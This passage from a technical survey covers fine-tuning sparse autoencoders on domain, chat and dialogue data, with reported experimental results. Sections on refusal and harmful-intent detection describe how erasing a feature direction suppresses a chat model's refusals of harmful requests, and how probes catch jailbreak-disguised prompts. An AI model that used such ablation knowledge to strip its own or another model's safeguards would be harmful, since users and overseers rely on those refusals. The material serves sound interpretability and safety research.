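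Lower perplexity could come from better use of common physics words, so the researchers also looked at rare ones. For every feature, they listed the ten tokens whose probability its direction raises most, then counted how many tokens in the physics papers appeared on at least one list. At an L0 of 100, the SAE fine-tuned on Contriever's selection covered a clearly higher share of the rare tokens than the control did, and many of these were physics terms. This is encouraging but indirect, because a feature can promote a word without representing the concept behind it. In an automated test, explanations of the fine-tuned SAE's features also predicted their activations no better than explanations of the control's features did. (A tilted loss, which the same paper tried, did better on that test.)

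### Eight million tokens from five biographies

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a retrieved corpus helps with a practical task. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, to train a classifier that tells professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could separate them by gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

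The repair method, SHIFT, finds the SAE features that the classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data. The researchers started with general SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and had been trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile. They then used Contriever to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile, with five biographies as the seed, and fine-tuned all the SAEs on those tokens once.

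| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General SAEs, gender features off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Fine-tuned SAEs, gender features off | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

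The paper emphasizes the rise in worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Once the classifier was retrained, the gain was only half a percentage point. Most people who could use SHIFT could also do this retraining, because it needs no new labels and only adjusts a linear classifier. For them, the better dictionary made almost no difference on this task.

The gap stayed large in a harsher version of the experiment, which kept only the first 4,096 features of each SAE. With the classifier retrained, the cut-down SAEs reached 57.1% in the worst group before fine-tuning and 88.5% after it. But an SAE that has lost seven eighths of its features would probably benefit from training on almost any text. Unlike the physics experiment, the biographies experiment had no control for this, because none of the SAEs it compared had been fine-tuned on random passages from the Pile, so it is unclear how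 much of the gain in either version came from retrieval.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because, at the same activation threshold, the fine-tuned SAEs had 908 active features and the general ones had 602. The extra features include some for gendered names and pronouns and some for the professions, as one would hope, but a less sparse dictionary also means more features to choose from in SHIFT. The researchers also used the balanced data to help choose which features to switch off. Someone with only the biased data would have to judge the features by reading them, and might do worse with either set of SAEs.

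### What the seed decides

The search retrieves text that resembles the seed in some respect, but the searcher doesn't control which respect. Five biographies may be enough to find more biographies, but they can't represent every profession or every way of writing about a person. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor or unrepresentative seed could produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts or inherits the seed's biases. They leave comparing different seeds to future work, so nobody yet knows how much the results would differ between two reasonable seeds for the same domain.

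A quick check is to split the seed in two, search with each half and see how much the results overlap. If they barely overlap, the seed is too small or covers several subjects that need separate searches. Given the physics results, it also makes sense to draw the seed from more than one format, such as papers, lecture notes and forum questions, and to keep one format out of the search as a test.

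The number of tokens seems to be less of an obstacle. At 4,096 tokens a batch, the physics fine-tune would have used only about 4.1 million of its 13.9 million retrieved tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained from scratch on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of general text with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the gap in loss recovered was modest.

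Individual features took far more data to stabilize. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Fine-tuning starts from a trained SAE, so the existing features are probably more stable than this. The new features may not be, and one that appears after one small retrieval run could be missing after the next, even if both SAEs reconstruct the domain equally well.

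The training text should be varied as well as plentiful. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took only 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many sources. In their paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and influential SAE paper from Anthropic, they found it important not to repeat data, and they list repeated passes and too many tokens per passage among the factors that affect how many features die. Ten thousand passages of a few hundred tokens each are therefore probably a better training set than a hundred long documents, even when the long documents rank higher.

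Retrieval fails if the corpus doesn't contain the text, and the alternative is to write some. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text on biological weapons to the SAE's training mix, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens. The note gives no measurements, and the researchers ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. Synthetic text tends to share one model's phrasing, so the risk that the SAE learns a template is at least as great as with a narrow seed.

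### Selecting by error instead of topic

All these methods require already knowing where the blind spot is. Another approach is to run the SAE over a large corpus and keep the text it reconstructs worst. This needs no seed and can find failures that nobody suspected. It also avoids training on passages the SAE already handles well, such as the many pages of ordinary prose about physicists that a topic search for physics will return.

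Some of the worst-reconstructed inputs are ones that retraining can't or shouldn't fix. Tokens with extreme norms may fill the top of a list ranked by reconstruction error, and the rest will include garbled text, broken encodings and tokens that wider SAEs also reconstruct badly.

In an image classification experiment, Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of small photographs, then ranked all the images by how much training on each one lowers its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of the ranking. Activations have no labels, but a corpus contains junk text, and a selection rule that favours large losses will select it just as reliably. Ghosh and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they chose activations that were far apart. Their method favoured activations with high norms, and the resulting SAEs usually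 recovered less of the loss than SAEs trained on random samples.

Selecting text first by error and then by topic works better than using either alone. One would collect the worst-reconstructed documents, discard the junk, group the rest by embedding, and use each coherent group as a seed for retrieval. Grouping also prevents one common failure from filling the whole selection. TracIn partly combines the two approaches by itself, since it gives large errors a high score only when they point in the same direction as the errors on the seed. No experiment so far has compared selection by topic with selection by error on the same blind spot using the same number of tokens.

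### Collecting the worst inputs again and again

The natural extension is to collect the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst, retrain on them, and repeat with the new worst inputs. No arXiv paper appears to test this, though informal trials may exist elsewhere.

The most similar published technique is neuron resampling, from Bricken and colleagues. Four times during training, they looked for dead features, meaning those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations and drew one activation for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the activation's loss. They set the dead feature's direction to that of the drawn activation and made the feature's encoder weights small so that it would at first fire only weakly.

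Restarting dead features at poorly reconstructed inputs worked better than leaving them alone or restarting them at random, which is some evidence that these inputs are good places to start new features. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Unlike the retraining loop, resampling doesn't change the training data, so common inputs keep their weight in the loss. It changes only where a few unused features start.

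A loop that changes the data has no such fixed reference. The linear autoencoder from the earlier example can keep only one of two coordinates. It starts with an error of 1 on the old data and 3 on the new. The loop selects the new data and retrains, which reverses the two errors. The old data now have the higher error, so the next round selects them and restores the original autoencoder. This cycle can repeat forever, with the error on the selected inputs falling from 3 to 1 in every round.

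A real SAE has many more features and some spare capacity among them, so it might make lasting progress before improving on one kind of text makes it worse on another. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure the error each round on fixed test sets, including general text, that the loop never selects from. Training a second SAE on the same number of randomly chosen tokens each round would show whether the selection helps beyond the extra training.

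## Fine-tuning on chat data

Chat text is easy to find, since public collections hold millions of dialogues, but it is less obvious what an SAE has to adapt to. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When an SAE trained on a base model and web pages is used on a chat model in conversation, both the text and the language model's weights are different. Because of the new weights, even an identical sentence produces different activations.

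The right training data depends on why the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations poorly. If the cause is the change in the model's weights, running the chat model on the old web text produces suitable activations. If the cause is the switch from web text to dialogue, the SAE needs to be trained on dialogue, though activations from the base model might be enough.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately. They trained TopK SAEs on web text at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to dialogue, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%, so by this count the text accounts for about two thirds of the increase. SAEs trained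 directly on the chat models and dialogue did about 9% better than the transferred ones, although they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception and lost almost nothing from either the change of weights or the change of text. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. That would explain why changing the weights matters little, but not why changing the text also matters little, since the SAEs for Qwen were trained on the same web text as the others.

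This design covers three of the four combinations of model and text. It omits the chat model reading web text, which would show the effect of the new weights alone.

### The same text in a different model

In 2024, researchers tested this combination on three fairly small open models. For each model, they trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, both using the Pile, and compared the two SAEs on the chat version's activations. They excluded tokens with extreme norms, less than 1% of the total.

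| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Spliced loss | Model's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat version | 101 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base version | 126 | 0.61 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat version | 27 | 0.76 | 3.42 | 2.99 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base version | 18 | 0.59 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat version | 60 | 0.79 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
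| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base version | 219 | −14.99 | 10.12 | 3.13 |

Judged by spliced loss, the base SAEs transferred well to Mistral and Qwen. On Qwen, the base SAE even beat the chat SAE while using fewer active features. But the base SAEs explained 8 and 17 points less variance than the chat SAEs did. Most of what they missed evidently has little effect on the next token, but it still matters for understanding what the model represents and not only what it will write next.

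The transfer failed completely on Gemma. The researchers also tested the SAEs on rollouts, which here are the chat model's own replies to about 50 instructions. The chat SAE recovered 96.7% of the loss, and the base SAE recovered −54.1%. The second figure is negative because splicing in the base SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 19.45, higher than the 12.73 from setting the activations to zero.

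The likely reason is that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's weights more than is usual for other models. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is therefore a useful check before reusing an SAE, and it takes little compute because it requires no activations. A single failure isn't enough to show how large a difference is too large. The failure doesn't seem to be common to the Gemma family, since the SAEs that Galichin and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 base models did transfer.

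Why does transfer work at all, when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour so much? The 2024 explanation was that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues consider this incomplete. They ran both versions of each model on identical web text and picked out the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13–17% of them, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed

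‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

The base SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance fine-tuning had moved that activation, so the SAE captured at least part of the movement. The set of active features changed considerably. Features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. If each model has 100 features active on a token, about 18 to 67 of them are shared.

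Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the model already had, so the old dictionary still works but its features activate in new places. Some of the change in which features are active may come from the TopK encoder's sensitivity to its input. They don't report how many features change between two activations from the *same* model that are as far apart as those of the base and fine-tuned models, so it's hard to know how much of the change fine-tuning caused. But if they are right, adapting an SAE to new weights should take little compute, because the SAE has few new directions to learn.

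### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

Fine-tuning did take little training for Mistral. The researchers continued training the base SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model and compared the result with the chat SAE, which had been trained on 800 million tokens. This time they kept the tokens with extreme norms.

| SAE used on Mistral-7B Instruct | Tokens from the chat model | L0 | Explained variance | Mean squared error | Spliced loss |
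|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 0 | 170 | 0.32 | 724,350 | 1.84 |
| Base SAE, fine-tuned | 5 million | 86 | 0.65 | 1,189 | 1.81 |
| Chat SAE, trained from scratch | 800 million | 101 | 0.69 | 1,054 | 1.78 |

The researchers used a simple recipe and did not tune it. They kept the learning rate and sparsity penalty from the original training, raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of the run and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. They also cut the batch from 4,096 tokens to 256. The fine-tune took about 19,500 steps, a tenth of the 195,000 in the full training, but used only 1/160 of the data because the batches were smaller. A second fine-tune, of the Qwen SAE on 2.5 million tokens, ended with a lower explained variance than the SAE trained from scratch (0.74 against 0.76) and a slightly lower spliced loss.

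The drop in squared error comes almost entirely from a few tokens. The unchanged base SAE had a mean squared error of 724,350 with the extreme tokens included and 1,327 without them. In Mistral's chat version, 0.2% of activations exceeded the researchers' threshold, and nearly all of these came from the start-of-text token or newlines. Handling these tokens outside the SAE, as Delisle and Tan do, might have removed most of that error without any training.

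The rest of the improvement is on ordinary tokens. The base SAE explained 0.61 of the variance when the researchers excluded the extreme tokens, and the fine-tuned SAE explained 0.65 with them included. This comparison is roughly fair, because including these tokens made almost no difference for the SAE trained from scratch. Fine-tuning therefore closed about half the gap between the base SAE and the 0.69 explained by the SAE trained from scratch, using fewer active features than either.

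The researchers fine-tuned the SAE for a chat model, but they took all 5 million training tokens and the test text from the Pile. The result therefore shows that an SAE can adapt to new weights with little training, but not how well it works on dialogue. The researchers did not fine-tune the Gemma SAE, which needed repair most, or check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret as those of the SAE trained from scratch.

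### The same model with different text

On rollouts of Mistral's own replies, the chat SAE's explained variance fell from 0.69 to 0.54, and the base SAE's from 0.61 to 0.50. Splicing in the chat SAE raised the loss by 0.30 on these replies, compared with 0.08 on web text. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile, so using the chat model's activations had not prepared the chat SAE for that model's replies.

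Following one SAE through both changes allows a comparison with the figures from Galichin and colleagues. The Mistral base SAE explained 0.68 of the variance on the base model and web text. This fell to 0.61 with the new weights and to 0.50 when the text changed too, so the change of text caused the larger drop, as in *Feature Drift*. For Qwen1.5, the same steps gave 0.74, 0.59 and 0.57, so the new weights caused nearly all of the drop. The two-thirds figure may therefore not hold for an untested model.

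Spliced loss can mislead on chat text. On the users' half of the conversation, the Mistral chat SAE lowered the loss from 3.25 to 3.17, a "recovery" of 100.9%, although it did not improve on the original activations. Chat training teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users type, so its loss on users' words is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction has kept what matters. Measuring the loss only on the model's replies avoids this problem, and explained variance works on both halves.

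In a second 2024 experiment, the same researchers isolated the effect of the training text. They trained two 32,768-feature SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. They used the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models, for the other. They put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, with each Pile passage formatted as a user message, so both SAEs were trained on text containing the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a turn.

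| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss when spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Dialogue | 57 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Web text | Dialogue | 75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue | Web text | 71 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Each SAE explains about 6 points less on the other's text while using more features per token. The two SAEs do equally well on the text they were trained on, so neither kind of text seems to be harder. When spliced into the model, the web SAE raises the loss on dialogue about 30% more than the dialogue SAE does, but the dialogue SAE raises the loss on web text more than twice as much as the web SAE does. Training only on dialogue is thus a poor choice for anyone who also needs the SAE on general text, and any fine-tune on a single domain has the same problem.

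### One feature or thirty-two for refusal

An average gap of 6 points can hide the loss of a single important concept, even if it looks tolerable. The researchers therefore looked at refusal, for which they had something like a correct answer. Galichin and colleagues recount that earlier work found one direction in a chat model's activations that controls refusal. Erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

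To find this direction r, one takes the activations just before the model's reply, averages them over harmful instructions, and subtracts the average over harmless ones. Doing the same with the SAE's reconstructions gives

r̂ = Σ (average fᵢ on harmful − average fᵢ on harmless) dᵢ

The constant vector b cancels, so each feature contributes its direction times the difference in its average activation. One term should dominate the sum if the SAE has a feature for refusal, but many terms will be about equally large if the concept is spread across the dictionary.

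The researchers computed r from 64 pairs of instructions. They kept the k features with the largest differences, refitted their weights to match r as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error. One feature from the dialogue SAE matched r better than 32 features from the web SAE. The dialogue SAE's top two features fired on the turn markers after harmful requests, and the third fired after harmless ones. The web SAE's top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's reply, and its second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

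The researchers also took the feature closest to r in each SAE and erased its direction from the model's activations while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the dialogue SAE's feature suppressed refusals better than erasing the web SAE's, and slightly better than erasing r itself. The web SAE's feature seems to represent harm as a topic, since it often fires on or around words such as "bomb" and not just at the end of a request. The frequency argument predicts this, because web pages often mention harmful things but rarely contain someone asking an assistant for help with them. The web SAE's dictionary therefore has room for the broad concept but not the narrow one.

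An SAE trained on the *base* model with dialogue reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with web text. For this concept at least, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the web-text SAE, so model-written replies were not essential here. They may matter more for concepts that appear mainly in replies.

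These results come from one small model, one older SAE design and one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. The case study in *Feature Drift* offers a partial check on a different model, Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues used only an SAE trained on the base model and web text, and chose the features whose activations in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. With the best 8 features, the cosine similarity to r was 0.30. With the best 64, it was 0.51, which still leaves about 74% of the squared length of r unaccounted for.

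Yet erasing the combination of 64 features cut the chat model's share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, roughly the same effect as erasing r. Adding the combination to harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time. When the researchers chose 64 features from the base model's activations instead, only 5 matched the original set, and erasing the new combination cut the share of safe answers only to about 70%.

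The general SAE's features therefore captured enough of refusal to control it, but only when many were used together, and selecting them required labelled examples. A person reading a list of active features would probably not have noticed the concept. Training on dialogue is most useful here because it can collect the concept into one or a few features, a change that reconstruction scores barely reflect.

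### Whole dialogues or blocks of text

If dialogue is the right text to train on, how it is prepared may also matter. SAEs are usually trained on documents joined end to end and cut into blocks of, say, 2,048 tokens. A token in the middle of a block can attend to everything before it, including the end of an unrelated conversation, so its activation differs from what it would be in real use.

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposes Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), which puts each dialogue into the model's chat format and runs it through the model separately. A buffer then mixes activations from many dialogues so that each SAE training batch stays varied. The abstract reports an error of 0.6468, compared with 5.1985 for the baseline.

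These two numbers are base-2 logarithms of the squared error for a standard SAE on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they cover only special tokens such as the turn markers. The baseline that scored 5.1985 was trained on blocks of the Pile, so it differs from FAST in both the text and how the researchers divided it. A second baseline, trained on blocks cut from the same dialogues as FAST, separates the two effects. All three SAEs were trained on 41 million tokens.

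| Training text | Error on special tokens (log₂) | Same, as plain squared error | Error on all tokens (log₂) | Same, as plain squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text in blocks | 5.1985 | 36.7 | 2.0024 | 4.0 |
| Dialogue in blocks | 1.5093 | 2.8 | 1.4749 | 2.8 |
| Whole dialogues (FAST) | 0.6468 | 1.6 | 1.3892 | 2.6 |

Switching from web pages to dialogue divides the error on special tokens by 13, and keeping the dialogues whole divides it by a further 1.8. This is unsurprising, since web pages don't contain the model's turn markers. Across all tokens, switching to dialogue lowers the error by 31% and keeping the dialogues whole lowers it by 6%. The contrast in the abstract therefore mostly reflects the choice of data for this SAE.

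The relative benefit of keeping dialogues whole and of switching from web text to dialogue depends on the type of SAE. Li and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature outputs zero below a learned threshold. For the same layer, keeping dialogues whole cut the all-token error by about 80%, while switching from web text to dialogue in blocks cut it by only 16%. But these SAEs had errors roughly 300 to 1,500 times smaller than the standard ones trained on the same text, which suggests that very many features were active at once. Li and colleagues compare error, loss and feature quality but not L0, so it is unclear whether the methods produced equally sparse SAEs.

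Training on whole dialogues, as FAST does, did not always give the best results. For standard SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on blocks of dialogue gave a lower error across all tokens than FAST in five of six settings, although FAST was far better on special tokens in each. Another test measured how much the SAEs shifted the model's next-token probabilities. FAST had the lowest overall divergence in 11 of 12 configurations. The exception was layer 20 of the 7B model, where FAST had a higher divergence than either baseline, and its divergence on special tokens was about 50 times that of training on blocks of dialogue.

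Li and colleagues explain the benefit by noise. They write the gradient from a block as the gradient from the clean dialogue plus a disturbance from the unrelated text. Assuming that the disturbance averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient, the variances add. Their analysis then implies that block training needs about

1 + (variance of the disturbance) / (variance of the clean gradient)

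times as many steps to reach the same point. To test this, they put 512 unrelated tokens in front of each dialogue. The ratio of signal to noise in the gradient fell over the first 100 steps, in Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.4 to about 0.25. Another test ruled out a simpler explanation, that FAST benefits from longer contexts: limiting it to the baseline's 2,048 tokens changed very little.

The prefix experiment measures gradients but not the finished SAE. If the disturbance does average out, it slows training without changing the result, and the advantage should shrink as training goes on. Nobody seems to have tested FAST at the 400 or 800 million tokens of the earlier experiments. The advantage may also arise because FAST shows the SAE more first tokens, which often have extreme norms. Every whole dialogue begins with one, while a block of 2,048 tokens may hold several dialogues but only one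 first position. This greater exposure would explain why the gains are largest and most regular on special tokens.

The best evidence for keeping dialogues whole is that it yields more features that respond to a consistent pattern. GPT-4o rated each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistent a pattern its five strongest contexts formed. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 7.0% of features scored 4 or 5 after training on web text in blocks, 10.2% after dialogue in blocks and 21.1% after whole dialogues. Keeping dialogues whole therefore raised the share more than switching from web text to dialogue did. The method also cut training time by 15–21%, so there is little reason not to use it when fine-tuning a general SAE on dialogue, although Li and colleagues trained all their SAEs from scratch.

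### Detecting harmful intent

The most practical test of chat training comes from a 2025 report of negative results by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. The first SAEs the team had released for Gemma 2 chat models, as part of Gemma Scope, were trained on the chat model's activations on web text formatted as user prompts, without any actual replies. When these SAEs did badly, the researchers suspected that the lack of dialogue was the cause.

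Smith and colleagues tried retraining SAEs from scratch on chat data only and fine-tuning existing ones, and both helped by similar amounts. Starting from the base model's SAE or the chat model's made no clear difference to detection, and neither did matching the total number of training steps. Adding the detection task's own prompts to the training text did not clearly help either. Resetting a share of the features at random, which was meant to free slots for new concepts, also did not clearly help, and it made the features harder to interpret in an automated test. They recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data, because this needs the least compute, but say their setup may have been too noisy to reveal real differences between the variants.

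To measure detection of harmful prompts, they trained classifiers on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT with about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets with unseen jailbreaks. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations, had an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) above 0.999. The best single SAE feature did much worse than the probe, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

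A classifier with more features, about 20, could fit the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected it to do better, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They also measured the blind spot more directly by training a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the raw activation, so that any drop in performance had to come from information the SAE had lost. On the new jailbreaks, the drop was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance, although it closed half the gap for single features. As with refusal, training on chat data seems to have done more to gather a concept into one feature than to restore what was missing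 from the reconstruction.

Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, objected to judging SAEs by this result. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not yield classifiers that generalize better than a linear probe, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough to define harmful intent. The DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the comparison with linear probes, but it matters much less for the comparison between SAEs before and after fine-tuning, where the task and the classifier stayed the same.

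The gap also appears outside chat. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE features as classifiers under difficult conditions. The features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent gain.

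## Fine-tuning all weights on one domain, and mixing in general text

Training only on dialogue lowered the Qwen SAE's explained variance on web text by about 7 points. The drop can be three or four times as large for narrower domains, because full fine-tuning does nothing to preserve what the general SAE could already reconstruct.

### The training run, step by step

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features on four layers of Gemma-2-2B to get features that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The paper gives an unusually complete recipe for this fine-tuning.

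Gemma Scope trained its SAEs on activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, then folded the scale into the weights so that the released SAEs accept raw activations. Anyone who resumes training has to undo this without knowing the original constant. Dugan and colleagues measured the root-mean-square length C of the activations on their own text, divided the SAE's offsets and thresholds by C, and trained on rescaled activations. After training, they folded the scale back in.

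Skipping this step would change the effect of the sparsity penalty. Training a JumpReLU SAE typically adds a fixed penalty to the loss for every active feature, here 0.0006. Sixty active features therefore add 0.036, which is noticeable next to a mean squared length of 1. If the raw activations were 100 units long, their squared length would be 10,000, and the same penalty would hardly limit the number of active features.

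They kept the original peak learning rate of 0.00007, reaching it over the first 1,000 steps and then lowering the rate along a cosine curve. Each batch held 4,096 tokens from a shuffled buffer of a million, so it mixed many documents. Language-model fine-tunes often use a much smaller rate. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), for example, used a thirtieth of the pretraining peak in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. A lower rate would probably change an SAE's old features less, so it's worth trying when performance on general text still matters.

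L0 can change even when the sparsity coefficient stays the same. With the coefficient kept at 0.0006, the fine-tuned SAEs of Dugan and colleagues used 49 to 74 features per token on a varied collection of documents, depending on the layer, but only 32 to 46 on academic peer reviews. A TopK SAE avoids this during training because k sets the number of active features, which makes it easier to compare results from before and after fine-tuning.

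Token budgets vary widely between experiments. Dugan and colleagues made four passes through their training text, while Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens per domain. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction often levels off early, so most repairs probably need fewer than a billion tokens.

The usual rule is to stop training when the error on held-out domain documents no longer falls, but this ignores general text. In the language models that Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned, the loss on general text rose throughout fine-tuning, even while the domain loss was still improving. It makes sense to record both errors at regular intervals and keep the intermediate checkpoints, because the best checkpoint for a user who needs both kinds of text may come well before the best one for the domain.

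### What the domain gains and general text loses

Koriagin and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained a general BatchTopK SAE (k = 50) on the output of the 24th block of Qwen-2.5-7B, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. In separate runs, they then fine-tuned all its weights on UN debates, Russian web text, and chemistry texts from CAMEL, a project on conversations between language models.

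| Domain | EV on the domain | EV on general text | L0 on the domain | L0 on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.850 | 0.719 → 0.515 | 56 → 50 | 50 → 81 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.837 | 0.719 → 0.448 | 47 → 50 | 50 → 95 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.829 | 0.719 → 0.517 | 57 → 50 | 50 → 66 |

Fine-tuning all the weights greatly improves reconstruction in the target domain. Using about 50 features, all three fine-tuned SAEs explain more of the variance in their domain than the general SAE explained on the web text it was trained on. Russian activations can therefore be described sparsely, and the general SAE must have had difficulty with them for some other reason.

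Fine-tuning on one domain makes reconstruction of general text worse. After the chemistry fine-tune, EV on English web pages is 0.448, slightly below the 0.455 that Russian text had before any retraining. The autoencoder now reconstructs chemistry well but nearly everything else poorly. Fine-tuning on UN debates lowered EV on general text by 20 points, even though the original autoencoder reconstructed the debates almost as well as general text (0.693 against 0.719).

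The rise in L0 makes the drop in general EV look smaller than it is. After training, a BatchTopK SAE needs a fixed threshold above which a feature counts as active. Koriagin and colleagues set each SAE's threshold on its training text. That is presumably why the fine-tuned SAEs use 50 features on their own domain and many more on web pages, where the same threshold lets through features that fit poorly. Raising the threshold until L0 returned to 50 would probably lower general EV further.

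Squared error gives no gradient to a feature that stays inactive, so features that never fire on chemistry should stay almost unchanged after fine-tuning on chemistry. Most of the damage to the SAE must then come from features that both kinds of text use, whose directions change to fit the domain, and from the constant vector b, which moves towards the average activation of the new text. The change also seems to involve many features, since copying only the 1,024 most changed ones back into the general SAE raised EV on UN debates to just 0.703.

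Bethune and colleagues found that forgetting in language models grows with the distance between the domain and general text. The three domains here don't follow that pattern. Russian started with by far the lowest EV, but training on it harmed the reconstruction of general text no more than training on the UN debates did. Perhaps Russian web pages cover so many subjects that they keep broad concepts in use, while chemistry texts use few of them, but three domains are too few to tell.

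The comparison doesn't include spliced loss for the fine-tuned SAEs, so we don't know how much worse the language model would predict general text when it runs on their reconstructions. It also doesn't include the learning rate used for fine-tuning, and a lower one might have caused less forgetting.

### How much domain text makes the trade worthwhile

Whether the exchange pays depends on what the SAE will read afterwards. Let s be the share of domain text in later use, g the rise in EV on the domain and c the fall in EV on general text. The average unexplained variance stays the same when s · g = (1 − s) · c, which gives

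s = c / (g + c)

For UN debates, this share is 0.204 / (0.157 + 0.204), or about 57%. Below that, the fine-tuned SAE reconstructs the user's text worse on average than the SAE it replaced.

This calculation counts a point of EV equally on both kinds of text. But EV is relative to the variance of the activations on each kind, and that variance may differ. Comparing actual squared errors requires multiplying g and c by their respective variances. The last two columns show how much this could change the result.

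| Domain | Break-even share, equal variances | Domain variance half the general | Domain variance twice the general |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 57% | 72% | 39% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| Russian | 35% | 52% | 21% |

All these shares are probably too low, because they ignore the additional features that the fine-tuned SAEs use on general text. Even so, they are high enough to rule out full fine-tuning for most general-purpose uses. For example, a team monitoring a chatbot in which 5% of conversations concern chemistry would lose far more than it gained.

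They also assume that one SAE has to process all the text. If a simple rule can sort the text, as with Russian and English, the user can keep both SAEs and apply each where it does better. The break-even share then doesn't matter, but the two SAEs no longer share features, which makes it harder to compare results across languages.

### Mixing general text back in

Mixing is the standard remedy for forgetting. If a share p of the training tokens is general text, the SAE minimises

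(1 − p) · domain loss + p · general loss

In the earlier example with two coordinates and one feature, mixing could only divide a fixed total error between the two datasets. Mixing can reduce the total when both kinds of text use a feature in slightly different directions. Suppose the best position for a shared feature is 0 on general text and 1 on domain text, and the added error on each grows with the square of the distance from its best position. If the feature fires equally often on both, training puts it at 1 − p.

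| General share p | Added error on general text | Added error on domain text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
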